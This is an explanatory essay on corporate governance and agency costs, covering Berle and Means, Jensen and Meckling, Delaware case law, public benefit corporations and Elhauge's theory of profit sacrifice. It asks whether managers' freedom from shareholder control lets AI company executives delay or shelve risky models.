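# Managerial slack and safety restraint at AI companies

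## Owners, managers and the gap between them

Corporate governance is the body of law, contract and custom that determines who runs a company and for whose benefit. In a company with outside investors, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives, who make most of the decisions. Executives do not always spend the shareholders' money as the shareholders would like. For most of a century, economists and lawyers have looked for ways to make them do so, such as audits, pay in company stock, the threat of a takeover and pressure from large investors, but none of these has worked completely.

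That shortfall may matter at the companies building the most capable AI systems, because some of the people in charge say they fear the technology could cause a catastrophe. Acting on that fear, by holding back a product or paying for safety work that earns nothing, costs shareholders money, so executives who did exactly what profit-minded shareholders wanted could not do it. On this view, which rests on some fairly old economics, the incomplete success of corporate governance is a kind of safeguard, and tighter control by investors would weaken it.

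### How control came apart from ownership

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that the largest American corporations no longer had dominant owners and that control was now largely separate from ownership. Means did the counting, according to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020), and part of it appeared shortly before the book in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). That article distinguished three things that the word "owner" tends to combine: an interest in a company's success, power over the company, and the daily work of managing it. Means placed control with whoever could in practice choose a majority of the board.

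Means then classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. Managers controlled 44% of them, and those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. Owners with half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth. In most of the rest, control came from a large minority holding or a legal device such as non-voting shares. Similar devices matter a good deal at AI companies today. Some of the classification was guesswork. Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies, but relied on press reports and Wall Street gossip for others.

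The Pennsylvania Railroad was his extreme case. Its largest shareholder owned 0.34% of the stock, its twenty largest together owned 2.7%, and no director owned as much as 0.1%. The managers kept control through the voting procedure. A small shareholder's own vote had almost no effect at the annual meeting, so the realistic choice was to stay silent or to sign a proxy, a form giving the vote to a committee. Management picked the committee and the committee elected the directors, so managers could more or less name their own successors.

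Shareholders could still revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, forced out its chairman, but only after an expensive public campaign for proxies whose outcome was long uncertain. Means doubted that a less famous and less wealthy holder of the same stake could have kept control.

Historians have since disputed how typical any of this was. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of the historians' work, grants that American public companies have never followed a single pattern, but concludes that the separation of ownership and control is still the right reference point for them. Berle and Means were concerned with more than shareholders' interests. They thought it conceivable, and almost essential if the corporate system was to last, that the people in control would become neutral administrators who weighed the claims of different groups in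 the community. That hope is a distant precursor of the argument about AI.

### What the gap costs

The modern theory dates from 1976. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, began with any contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide differently from how the principal would wish. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of three items:

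- monitoring, which is what owners spend to watch and steer managers, and which includes budget limits, operating rules and incentive pay as well as audits;
- bonding, which is what managers spend to guarantee their own good conduct, for instance by accepting contractual limits on their decisions, even though such limits can also cost the company good opportunities;
- residual loss, which is the value owners still lose because managers' decisions differ from the ones that would serve them best, after all the monitoring and bonding.

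The residual loss arises because a manager who owns part of a company bears only part of any loss in value her decisions cause. Jensen and Meckling illustrated this with a manager who holds 95% of the stock and so bears 95 cents of each dollar of company value that she gives up. The effect is larger when her stake is closer to that of a hired executive or a heavily diluted founder. Suppose she owns 5% of a company worth $10 billion and approves a project she personally cares about, which lowers the company's value by $100 million. Her shares lose $5 million, and the other shareholders lose the remaining $95 million. A sole owner would approve the project only if it were worth at least $100 million to her, but the 5% owner has reason to approve it if it is worth more than $5 million to her. In general, a manager with a share α of the stock loses α dollars for each dollar of company value she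 uses up, so she has reason to continue until the last dollar brings her only α dollars' worth of satisfaction.

She can buy whatever she likes at this discount, and the paper's examples include office furnishings, supply contracts for friends and a bigger computer than the work requires. They also include charitable contributions, so the theory already covers an executive who wants her company to do less harm. Jensen and Meckling suspected that the most serious loss comes when a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for difficult new ventures, and may avoid them because they are a lot of trouble. Private benefits are the things managers take for themselves, including perks, an easy life, prestige and the pleasure of running a larger empire.

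This does not necessarily cheat outside shareholders. Say a founder owns all of a company worth $100 million and sells 95% of it. If buyers expect her to spend $4 million of its value on things she cares about once they bear most of the cost, they will value the company at $96 million and pay $91.2 million for their share. Her remaining 5% is worth $4.8 million, which leaves her with $96 million, so she bears the whole $4 million cost when she sells. But if she later spends more than the buyers expected, they bear most of the excess.

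### Why owners stop before the gap closes

Owners could in principle keep adding auditors, rules and reports until managers had no freedom left. It would not pay them to. Jensen and Meckling assumed that each extra dollar of monitoring cuts the manager's freedom by less than the one before, and they wrote the value of the company as

V = V̄ − F(M, α) − M

where V̄ is its value under a manager who takes nothing, M is spending on monitoring, and F(M, α) is the most that a manager with share α can use up at that level of monitoring. Owners gain from more monitoring only while an extra dollar of M lowers F by more than a dollar. The figures below are invented, but they have the shape that the theory assumes.

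| Spent on monitoring ($m) | Most the manager can still use up ($m) | Total cost to owners ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

The owners stop spending at $2 million because a third million would save them only $0.8 million. The manager can still use up $4 million of the company's value, and shareholders who care only about returns are content to leave it there. This $4 million is slack, the amount of company value that managers can give up before owners overrule or replace them. Slack is an upper limit on the residual loss, since a manager may leave some of it unused. The two are equal only if she uses all of it.

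Jensen and Meckling insisted that this leftover slack is not a sign of waste, because calling it inefficient compares the real world with one in which supervision is free. But the slack does shrink when monitoring gets cheaper. If each monitoring step in the table cost half as much, owners would take the third step as well, and slack would fall from $4 million to $3.2 million. Making managers easier to steer or tying their pay more closely to the share price also reduces slack. "Investor alignment" is a convenient label for all such arrangements.

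Slack also varies between companies. It is larger where outsiders find it hard to judge performance and where the manager's knowledge is hard to replace, and smaller where a buyer could take over the company and run it differently. Competition does not eliminate slack, because a company's agency costs do not put it at a disadvantage when all its rivals have agency costs at least as large. Estimating the size of slack at an AI company, in dollars or months of delay, is a separate and harder problem.

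### Two kinds of restraint

Restraint here means safety spending, delay, limited access or cancellation that an AI company chooses and that no law requires. Saying that a company "chooses" is shorthand. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, since what it does is the outcome of a bargain among people who want different things. When a company delays a model, the people who decided on the delay may not be the people who bear the losses from it.

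Some restraint is good business. Suppose engineers find that a new coding assistant can leak one customer's files to another, and the company delays the release for three weeks to fix the flaw. The delay costs some sales, but lawsuits and lost contracts would have cost more, so shareholders who care only about returns would also have ordered it. Such profit-compatible safety doesn't require managerial slack. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges this motive where customers demand safe products or companies fear costly regulation, but also predicts that competition between laboratories will distort the calculation.

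Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, and its testers conclude that a finished model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone cause a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Six more months of work would remove the risk and cost $2 billion in lost sales. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the public should want the delay. But the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss from the disaster is at most $0.5 billion. The delay would cost them at least $1.5 billion more than it saves them. An executive who orders it anyway is practicing profit-sacrificing restraint, and that net loss has to come out of slack. If she owns 5% of the stock, her share of the loss is at least $75 million.

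The legal scholar Elhauge (2005) drew the same distinction for corporate good works in general in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*. He observed that nobody disputes that managers should do good when it raises profits, and that the serious question is whether they should when it lowers them. He also suspected that many claims that responsible conduct is profitable are made to give managers cover for conduct that isn't. An executive who is sacrificing profit has good reason to call the decision prudent, which makes the two kinds of conduct hard for outsiders to tell apart.

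### The argument, premise by premise

The case for managerial slack as a source of AI safety needs four premises, and any of them could be false.

1. Owners want less restraint than the public needs.
2. Some managers want more restraint than owners do.
3. Owners cannot fully see or control what managers do.
4. Managers spend part of that freedom on restraint.

The conclusion is that closing the gap between owners and managers removes the restraint that managers were paying for out of it.

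The first premise depends on who bears the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety policy in which an AI developer concedes that AI development may impose "serious negative externalities on society", meaning harms to people outside the company. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, adds to the problem. Jensen and Meckling noted that the rule shifts risk rather than removing it. They had creditors in mind, but in a catastrophe much of the risk would shift to strangers. The premise would fail if owners bore enough of the harm themselves. Large investment funds might, because the funds with trillions of dollars at stake in frontier AI also own nearly every other large company in the world, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out.

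Premise 2 is about what particular people want, which theory cannot settle. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the leaders of four frontier laboratories have responded to a public call to "pace the frontier", but a public response is easy to give and so is weak evidence of what they want. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by contrast, predicts that incentives will push AI managers towards short-term revenue growth at the expense of long-term safety. If managers do behave this way, the conclusion reverses, and closer control by owners would produce more restraint.

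The third premise has solid general theory behind it but may not hold at every company. Means's example of a company without the gap was Ford, which Henry Ford ran and which he and his family owned outright. The fourth requires more than good intentions, because a manager who sincerely wants caution can still use her freedom to pursue a larger company and a quieter life. Elhauge's case for leaving managers discretion assumes that public-spirited uses of slack mostly displace selfish ones, and whether they do is an empirical question.

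Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to restraint that sacrifices profit. Managers who obeyed their shareholders perfectly would still fix the leaking coding assistant, because the shareholders would insist on it.

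## How corporate law lets managers give up profit

Suppose the directors of the $500 billion AI company vote to permanently shelve the model that worried their testers instead of delaying it, at an expected cost of $10 billion in lost sales. The company is an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. A shareholder who thinks the directors have given away his money sues them.

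A stockholder who sues directors for giving up profit will probably lose before any trial, even though directors may not ignore profit. Delaware judges separate the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to decide whether they did it. The standard of conduct is strict. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Cook (2026) restated that directors of a traditional corporation must try to maximize its long-term value for stockholders and may look after other people only as a means to that end. The standard of review is far looser for most decisions, and this difference gives managers much of their legal freedom.

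### What the shareholder has to show

The looser test is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess a business decision that is disinterested, informed and made in good faith. The judge presumes that the directors' decision meets this standard, and a shareholder who sues has to allege specific facts that suggest otherwise. Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder usually also has to explain why he did not leave the lawsuit to the board.

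In a chapter called *Why Didn't the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?*, the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge lists what can defeat the business judgment rule: fraud, illegality, self-dealing, an uninformed decision or waste of the company's assets. Nobody alleges fraud or illegality here, so the shareholder can argue any of the other three, or a lack of good faith.

- He could allege self-dealing if, for example, the directors owned shares in a rival laboratory that would gain from the cancellation.
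- He could allege that the directors did not inform themselves. But he would have to show gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness, as Cook notes. Directors who read the test results and the sales estimate are safe even if most people would have drawn a different conclusion from them.
- He could allege waste, for which the company must have received essentially nothing for what it gave up. This company still has the model, and it has avoided whatever lawsuits the release might have brought.
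- He could allege bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly acted for some purpose other than the company's good. Here their motives start to matter.

If he cannot support any of these, the judge dismisses the case without asking whether shelving the model was wise. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so directors at many companies could owe damages only for disloyalty or bad faith.

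A plausible long-run business reason usually ends the suit because judges have no reliable way to disprove it. The directors can say that a disaster would have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. In the example, their decision may well lose shareholders money overall, but the court does not calculate that. Elhauge argues that courts would defer to directors in this way even if the law's only aim were shareholders' profits. Litigation is slow, expensive and prone to error, and a court that can see a short-run loss still can't rule out a long-run gain in goodwill. Having judges monitor operating decisions would therefore cost shareholders more than the slack it removed.

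### Baseball, cars and classified ads

*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is the standard example of this deference. By 1966 every major-league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs played night games at home, and the Cubs were losing money. A minority shareholder sued to make them install lights. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, had refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighborhood. The shareholder also alleged that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether the club would gain financially.

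The Illinois court dismissed the suit anyway. The judges themselves suggested business reasons for Wrigley's decision, such as that a run-down neighborhood might keep fans away and that the club had an interest in the value of its property, but they did not decide that he was right. They also held that directors need not copy their competitors, even when their own company is losing money. An AI company could cite that holding to defend withholding a model when its rivals have all released similar ones.

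Henry Ford had fared worse in court with a similar attitude. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), shareholders with about 10% of the stock sued because Ford was spending money on expansion instead of dividends. He testified that he wanted to spread the benefits of the industrial system to his workers. Kawaguchi cites a law professor who ranks this testimony among the worst any corporate defendant has ever given. The Michigan court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered Ford to pay a dividend, but it let the expansion go ahead. Ford soon bought out the other shareholders, which is how his company became the wholly family-owned firm in Means's study.

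The Delaware courts considered this question in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, had two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who did not want to make more money from it. The auction company eBay had bought 28.4% of the stock in 2004. After eBay started a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a measure that penalizes anyone who acquires a large block of shares. It effectively stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block. They said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might own the company after their deaths.

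Courts review poison pills under enhanced scrutiny, a tougher test than the business judgment rule. The directors have to prove that they faced a real threat and responded reasonably. Newmark and Buckmaster barely tried to show that their culture was good for profits, and the judge found that their real aim was to punish eBay. He accepted that they sincerely did not want to maximize shareholders' wealth, but said that they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money. Such a company has to promote its value for stockholders, he wrote, and "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the pill and a related issue of stock but left in place a change in how the company elected its directors, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

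So a board that openly disclaims profit can lose in court, but Wrigley came close to doing so and won. Much of the difference is probably due to what the judges were asked to change. Ford was withholding cash from his shareholders, and the craigslist directors were interfering with a shareholder's freedom to sell. None of the three courts told a company what products to offer, and craigslist remained free to keep its ads free of charge. Shelving an AI model is an operating decision, like Wrigley's decision to play baseball in the afternoon. The *eBay* opinion confirms that under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational belief that charity, higher wages or a particular culture eventually helps shareholders.

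### Why directors give business reasons

Still, a careful lawyer would not let the AI company's directors talk like Ford. The directors could record in the minutes that they are shelving the model because a disaster would ruin the company's reputation and invite regulation. Suppose they instead record that shelving it will cost shareholders $10 billion with no prospect of getting the money back, and that they are doing it because it is right. The decision is the same, but they have given the shareholder an argument that they acted in bad faith. He can often get the minutes, because Delaware lets shareholders demand certain company records.

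In Elhauge's example, a timber company that declines to clear-cut its land can justify the decision by citing future harvests and public goodwill, but it loses that cover if a manager admits that these will never match the profit from cutting. Elhauge thinks the law allows even an admitted sacrifice, and notes that no state has a statute imposing a duty to maximize profit and that every state authorizes unprofitable corporate donations. Others read Delaware law more strictly. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, a review of Bainbridge's book *The Profit Motive*, disputes parts of Bainbridge's argument but agrees that the board of a solvent public company in Delaware has a formal duty to maximize shareholders' wealth. Because *eBay* and *Drakes Landing* were both decided after Elhauge wrote, the stricter reading looks like the safer guide for a Delaware director. The disagreement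 matters mainly when directors refuse to give a business reason for their decision.

### How much, and when the company is for sale

Donations are the clearest case of open generosity, and judges do look at their size. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a shareholder challenged a Delaware company's gift of stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation, which planned to use it for a camp for underprivileged boys. The judge asked whether the gift was reasonable, using as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, then 5% of taxable income. He upheld the gift.

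No comparable percentage exists for operating decisions. The $10 billion in the example is 2% of the company's value, but it is an estimate of sales the company never made, and the directors can dispute it. A court would be more likely to apply the waste test, which almost no plaintiff meets.

The directors have much less freedom if they decide to sell control of the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), they must then seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders, and judges apply enhanced scrutiny to how they do so. Suppose one bidder offers $500 billion and promises to keep a dangerous model locked away, while another offers $520 billion and plans to release it next month. If both bids are equally certain to close, the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have to prefer the second, even though they could have shelved the model themselves with little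 legal risk before deciding to sell.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Since 2013, Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen such companies that have listed their shares or plan to, and mentions AI among their industries.

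If the company in the example were one of these, its directors could write the second version of the minutes, because concern for people outside the company would be part of their job. They would not have to justify it by citing goodwill or avoided lawsuits. Section 365 also protects their decision by treating them as having met their duties to stockholders if they were informed and disinterested and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) describes this as a statutory business judgment rule.

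*Drakes Landing* is the first substantial test of how far the protection goes. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, needed cash quickly in January 2025 to satisfy its lenders. Two investment funds that already owned a quarter of its stock offered $20 million, on terms that would eventually raise their holding to about 85%. The funds would convert their existing loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Shareholders with more than half the stock demanded a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without one, other shareholders sued, and Cook dismissed the case.

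Cook held that *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, because they must balance three interests and so cannot pursue only one. The AI company's directors could therefore at least consider the $500 billion bid. Cook left open whether judges should still ask if the balancing was reasonable. Even under that tougher test, he reasoned, shareholders would have to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and this complaint was only about price.

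In *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, Glover and Korn (2026) warn against reading too much into the ruling. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and not grossly negligent, they had not asked for the company's records before suing, and a higher court may disagree. Glover and Korn advise boards to keep a record showing that they considered all three interests. A frank note about helping outsiders at shareholders' expense is useful evidence for the board of a public benefit corporation, though it would be a legal risk at an ordinary corporation.

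None of this obliges a board to be careful. Directors who read the same warning from their testers, weighed it and released the model anyway could claim the same protection. At MPower, that protection covered a deal that handed control to two investment funds, so it hardly favors the public over investors. People whom a released model might harm cannot enforce the balancing duty, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in avoiding that harm.

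Only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth of shares, if that is less. For a $500 billion company, 2% is $10 billion. Listing the company would lower the minimum to $2 million, a factor of 5,000. A stockholder who wanted more caution could meet that minimum as easily as one who wanted more profit, and both would then face the same protective test.

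The form has also become easier to abandon. Glover and Korn note that in 2020 Delaware dropped its requirement that a supermajority of stockholders approve a conversion to or from an ordinary corporation.

### Suits over what the company said

Federal securities law gives investors a different kind of claim, based on what a company told them. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements that matter to investors. A shareholder has to show that he relied on the statement when he bought or sold, that he lost money when the truth came out, and that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Buyers can recover from the company for a material misstatement in those documents without proving intent.

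Safety statements can lead to such claims. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's earlier assurances about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. An AI company would be similarly exposed if it told investors that it never releases a model without a certain test, skipped the test, and its shares fell after an accident. Vague statements about taking safety seriously are much harder to sue over, because judges usually assume that no investor relies on them. The law therefore discourages companies from breaking safety promises, but it also gives them a reason to make few promises in the first place.

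Investors can also sue over a shelved model if executives told them the launch was on schedule when they knew it wasn't. A company can lower this risk by warning in its prospectus, the document that describes shares to prospective buyers, that it may delay or cancel products for safety reasons even when this hurts returns. Investors would then struggle to argue that the company had hidden its priorities. But the warning has to be specific and current. Saying that a delay "may" happen gives little protection to executives who have already decided on one. The warning also doesn't change the directors' duties to stockholders.

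If a frank warning leads buyers to expect that a company will give up some profit, they will pay less for its shares, as they did when the founder sold 95% of her company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock.

### After the directors win

The AI company's directors have won the lawsuit, but shareholders can still vote them out at the annual meeting, and no court will protect them from that. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* argues that the profit duty is enforced in practice through shareholders' exclusive right to choose directors. Individuals held roughly two-thirds of the stock in 1979, whereas institutions now hold over 70%, and the review concludes that little of managers' old slack remains. This conclusion is about investors' power,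 since the business judgment rule still stands, and it fits a company with widely held voting shares better than one whose founders can outvote everyone else. Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself change who votes. Unless the charter gives someone else the right to choose directors, shareholders who want the model released can elect a board that will release it.

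## Whether managers use their freedom for the public

Until shareholders replace them, executives can use their freedom to withhold a dangerous model or to build a grander headquarters. Elhauge gives the most developed argument that managers use a good share of this freedom for the public. He argues that managers have to face the people a company harms, and that markets limit how much they can give away in response. He doesn't assume that managers are kinder than shareholders. His main example is again the timber company, and parts of the argument fit an AI company less well.

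### Harms that the law misses

Lawmakers and judges never know everything about who is doing harm. Any rule they write therefore allows some harmful conduct or punishes some harmless conduct, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Elhauge imagines a state that films everyone all the time at no cost. People would lose their privacy and much of their willingness to experiment, and courts would still disagree about what the films showed. So even the best achievable laws leave some harmful conduct legal. Roe's 2005 comment on Elhauge, *On Sacrificing Profits in the Public Interest*, summarizes the point: regulators are not omniscient.

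People refrain from some legal acts because others would think badly of them or because they would think badly of themselves. Elhauge calls these pressures social and moral sanctions.

This part of the argument holds up well for AI. A company's own testers learn what a new model can do before any regulator does, and lawmakers who want to ban dangerous releases have to define them before anyone has built the systems. The threat of damages is not enough either, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

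### Who has to face the critics

If the owner of a small timber business clears a hillside, her neighbors will complain to her. If a hundred thousand shareholders own the business, hardly any of them know the hillside exists, nobody blames them for clearing it, and any who objected would have too few votes to change anything. Managers who did exactly what these shareholders wanted would behave as though social and moral sanctions did not exist. Elhauge thinks a strict legal duty to maximize profit would make matters worse, because whichever shareholder cared least about the hillside could sue to enforce it.

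Managers are easier to blame than shareholders because reporters know their names and employees ask them awkward questions. Managers with some slack can respond to this pressure, and Elhauge expects the company's conduct to improve when they do, provided society's norms are mostly sound.

The contrast between remote owners and managers exposed to public disapproval is weaker at some AI companies. A private company may have a few dozen large, well-known investors, and critics can shame them too. Where one person controls the votes, Elhauge would let her decide whether to give up profit, since she feels the disapproval and can act on it. But if a founder has far more votes than shares, most of the money she gives up belongs to other people.

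A bigger difficulty is that disapproval tends to follow harm that people can see, such as a cleared hillside. If a company releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, probably nothing will happen, and outsiders may never learn of the risk. A chatbot that insults customers will bring more complaints than a model that could help a terrorist but so far hasn't, so managers who respond to criticism would use their slack on stopping the insults. Conscience can still restrain an executive who has read the test results and knows about the danger, even if nobody else does. But the outcome then depends heavily on the character of a few people, some of whom may care more about being admired for getting there first.

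### Whether caution replaces perks

Managers who can give away other people's money might give away too much. Elhauge's main answer is that a manager's donations substitute for spending on her own perks. Investors and competitors limit how much value she can give up in total, and shareholders who look only at the bottom line don't mind where it goes. In a passage that Aspen Publishing's *Room to Argue* reprints, he compares renting a luxury box at a stadium with donating to a local charity. If a manager is already using all her slack, any money she gives to the charity must come out of the budget for the box. Shareholders lose nothing and the public gains. The manager has no reason to give too much, because she is giving up something she enjoys.

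This only works if she is using all her slack. In the monitoring example, the owners left the manager $4 million of slack. If she spends all of it on herself and then moves $1 million to safety, the owners still lose $4 million. But if she had been content with $2.5 million of perks, the $1 million of safety spending adds to the owners' loss, raising it to $3.5 million.

Substitution is plausible for modest safety budgets at an AI company. An executive could give a testing team the computing time that she would otherwise have spent on a glamorous research project. But giving up perks such as stadium boxes would not offset the six-month delay, which has a net cost of at least $1.5 billion. She would have to drop something comparably large, such as an acquisition she wanted mainly for the prestige. If she has no such plans, nearly the whole cost comes on top of what she already takes.

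Elhauge also argues that society can tolerate some excess generosity. In the example, the delay would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, but shareholders would pay at most $0.5 billion for it. Suppose a very anxious executive would pay up to $15 billion. If the delay cost $12 billion, she would order it and leave society $2 billion worse off. If it cost $5 billion, the shareholders would refuse it and leave society $5 billion worse off. The public does better with the executive in charge unless her limit exceeds $10 billion by more than the shareholders' limit falls below it.

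Competition for customers and capital, takeover threats, shareholders' votes and pay in company stock all limit total slack. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) found some evidence that competition matters by studying state laws that protected managers from takeovers. After the laws passed, companies in uncompetitive industries performed significantly worse, but companies in competitive industries did not. If the same is true in AI, executives facing close competitors have less to spend on anything, including safety.

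These limits stop working on managers who no longer care about the company's future or their own jobs. Elhauge calls this a last-period problem, and his standard case is a company that is up for sale. An executive who believes that the next model could decide the fate of the world is in a similar position, since she will hardly worry about losing her job next year. She might shelve the model regardless of the cost, or rush it out because she thinks a rival's would be worse. Elhauge suggests that managers exceed their discretion if they change the company's conduct in a way that clearly cuts profits by more than 10%, a figure he takes from the religious tithe. That ceiling would restrain her from shelving the model but not from rushing it out.

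### Other people's money

In a 1970 essay in the *New York Times*, the economist Milton Friedman objected that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires is spending someone else's money on a general social interest. Critics in this tradition compare her decision to a tax on shareholders who disagree with her. At an AI company, the complaint would be that an unelected executive is making investors pay for her personal view of a disputed risk.

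The objection is strongest for spending that shareholders could do themselves. If the company wants to give $50 million to a university's safety institute, it could instead pay the money to shareholders and let each of them choose a cause. But a shareholder who thinks the company's new model is dangerous can't undo its release by giving away her dividend. Elhauge makes this distinction between donations and operating decisions. He also rejects the comparison with a tax, because it assumes that shareholders were entitled to the maximum profit, which is the point in dispute. Investors who bought shares under a rule that lets managers give up some profit are getting what they should have expected.

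Shareholders may also have already received something in return for a company's restraint. *Room to Argue* describes a town that is lenient with a company over zoning because it expects the company to avoid some profitable but harmful pollution. When the company later gives up that profit, it looks like a sacrifice, but the company has already benefited from the lenient zoning. An AI company might similarly attract researchers who would not work there if they expected it to release anything that sold. If the law then forced managers to release whatever was most profitable, researchers would have no reason to rely on such understandings.

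Other economists have answered Friedman by asking what shareholders want. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, Oliver Hart and a co-author think directors should maximize shareholders' welfare, not just the value of their shares. Many people pay extra for an electric car because they care about more than money, and they may want the companies they own to act the same way. In Morgan and Tumlinson's formal model, shareholders value public goods, but each is tempted to let the others pay for them. Paying through the company helps solve this problem and leaves shareholders better off even though they earn less.

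These are good arguments for restraint, but they don't show that slack is useful. If most shareholders want a dangerous model delayed, giving them tighter control over managers would help.

Another worry is that managers can use the same freedom to serve themselves. Donohue notes in *Does Greater Managerial Freedom to Sacrifice Profits Lead to Higher Social Welfare?* that the right wording protects virtually any business decision. That would include a wasteful project meant mainly to make an executive famous.

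Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a general argument of this kind against relying on corporate leaders' goodwill in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). An executive who may weigh the interests of employees, customers and the public can defend almost any decision as good for one of these groups, so no group can hold her to account. Because her pay and job depend mainly on shareholders, she has little reason to help the others at shareholders' expense. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expected leaders to use this protection from accountability mostly for themselves. They also feared that hopes of voluntary good behavior would weaken the pressure for regulation. An AI company's safety promises could do harm in this way if legislators took them as a reason to delay regulation.

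Elhauge replies in part that he defends only limited discretion. He does not want managers to owe legal duties to everyone, and he agrees that their main job is to make money. But his argument still requires social and moral pressure to be strong enough to compete with pay and self-interest, and that pressure clearly isn't equally strong for everyone. The law professor Jill Fisch gave an illustration in a 1997 article that Aspen Publishing also excerpts. IBM donated $118.3 million to charity in 1992, while Albert Dunlap, the head of the appliance maker Sunbeam, publicly opposed corporate giving and had closed the charitable foundation at his previous company, Scott Paper.

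### The quiet life

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear from shareholders.

An American state's takeover law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two plants in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained protection from takeovers. The data covered about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995 and contained 224,188 observations,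 each recording one plant in one year.

| Outcome | Change after a company gained protection |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | Up about 1% |
| Wages in head offices and similar offices | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that the company shuts or sells a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that it builds or buys a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from about 6.5% |
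| Size of the company | No significant change |
| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points, from about 21% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign, apart from a larger office staff, that managers with more freedom build empires, as economists had often assumed. The protected managers closed fewer plants and opened fewer new ones. Closing a plant can mean confronting a union, and opening one takes a lot of difficult work. The managers also paid their workers more, perhaps to avoid conflict. The plants became less productive, so the higher wages did not pay for themselves.

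None of these outcomes measures harm to the public, so the results cannot show whether the protected managers became more careful. They suggest that slack benefits the people managers see at work. At an AI company those people are mostly employees, and the public would gain only if the employees cared more about safety than about the value of their shares. A manager who wants a quiet life might be slow to start a risky project, which is a form of caution. But canceling a finished model means a conflict with the team that built it, and protected managers seem to have avoided such decisions.

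These percentages should be read with some caution. Karpoff and Wittry argue in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* that many studies based on these takeover laws ignore the companies' legal circumstances. How much a law protected managers depended on which other defenses the company already had, such as a poison pill. Karpoff and Wittry do not accept the stronger criticism that the laws added no protection. Giroud and Mueller also found support for the quiet-life explanation, since wages and overhead costs rose only in uncompetitive industries, but they relied on the same laws.

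### Social ratings and the dividend tax

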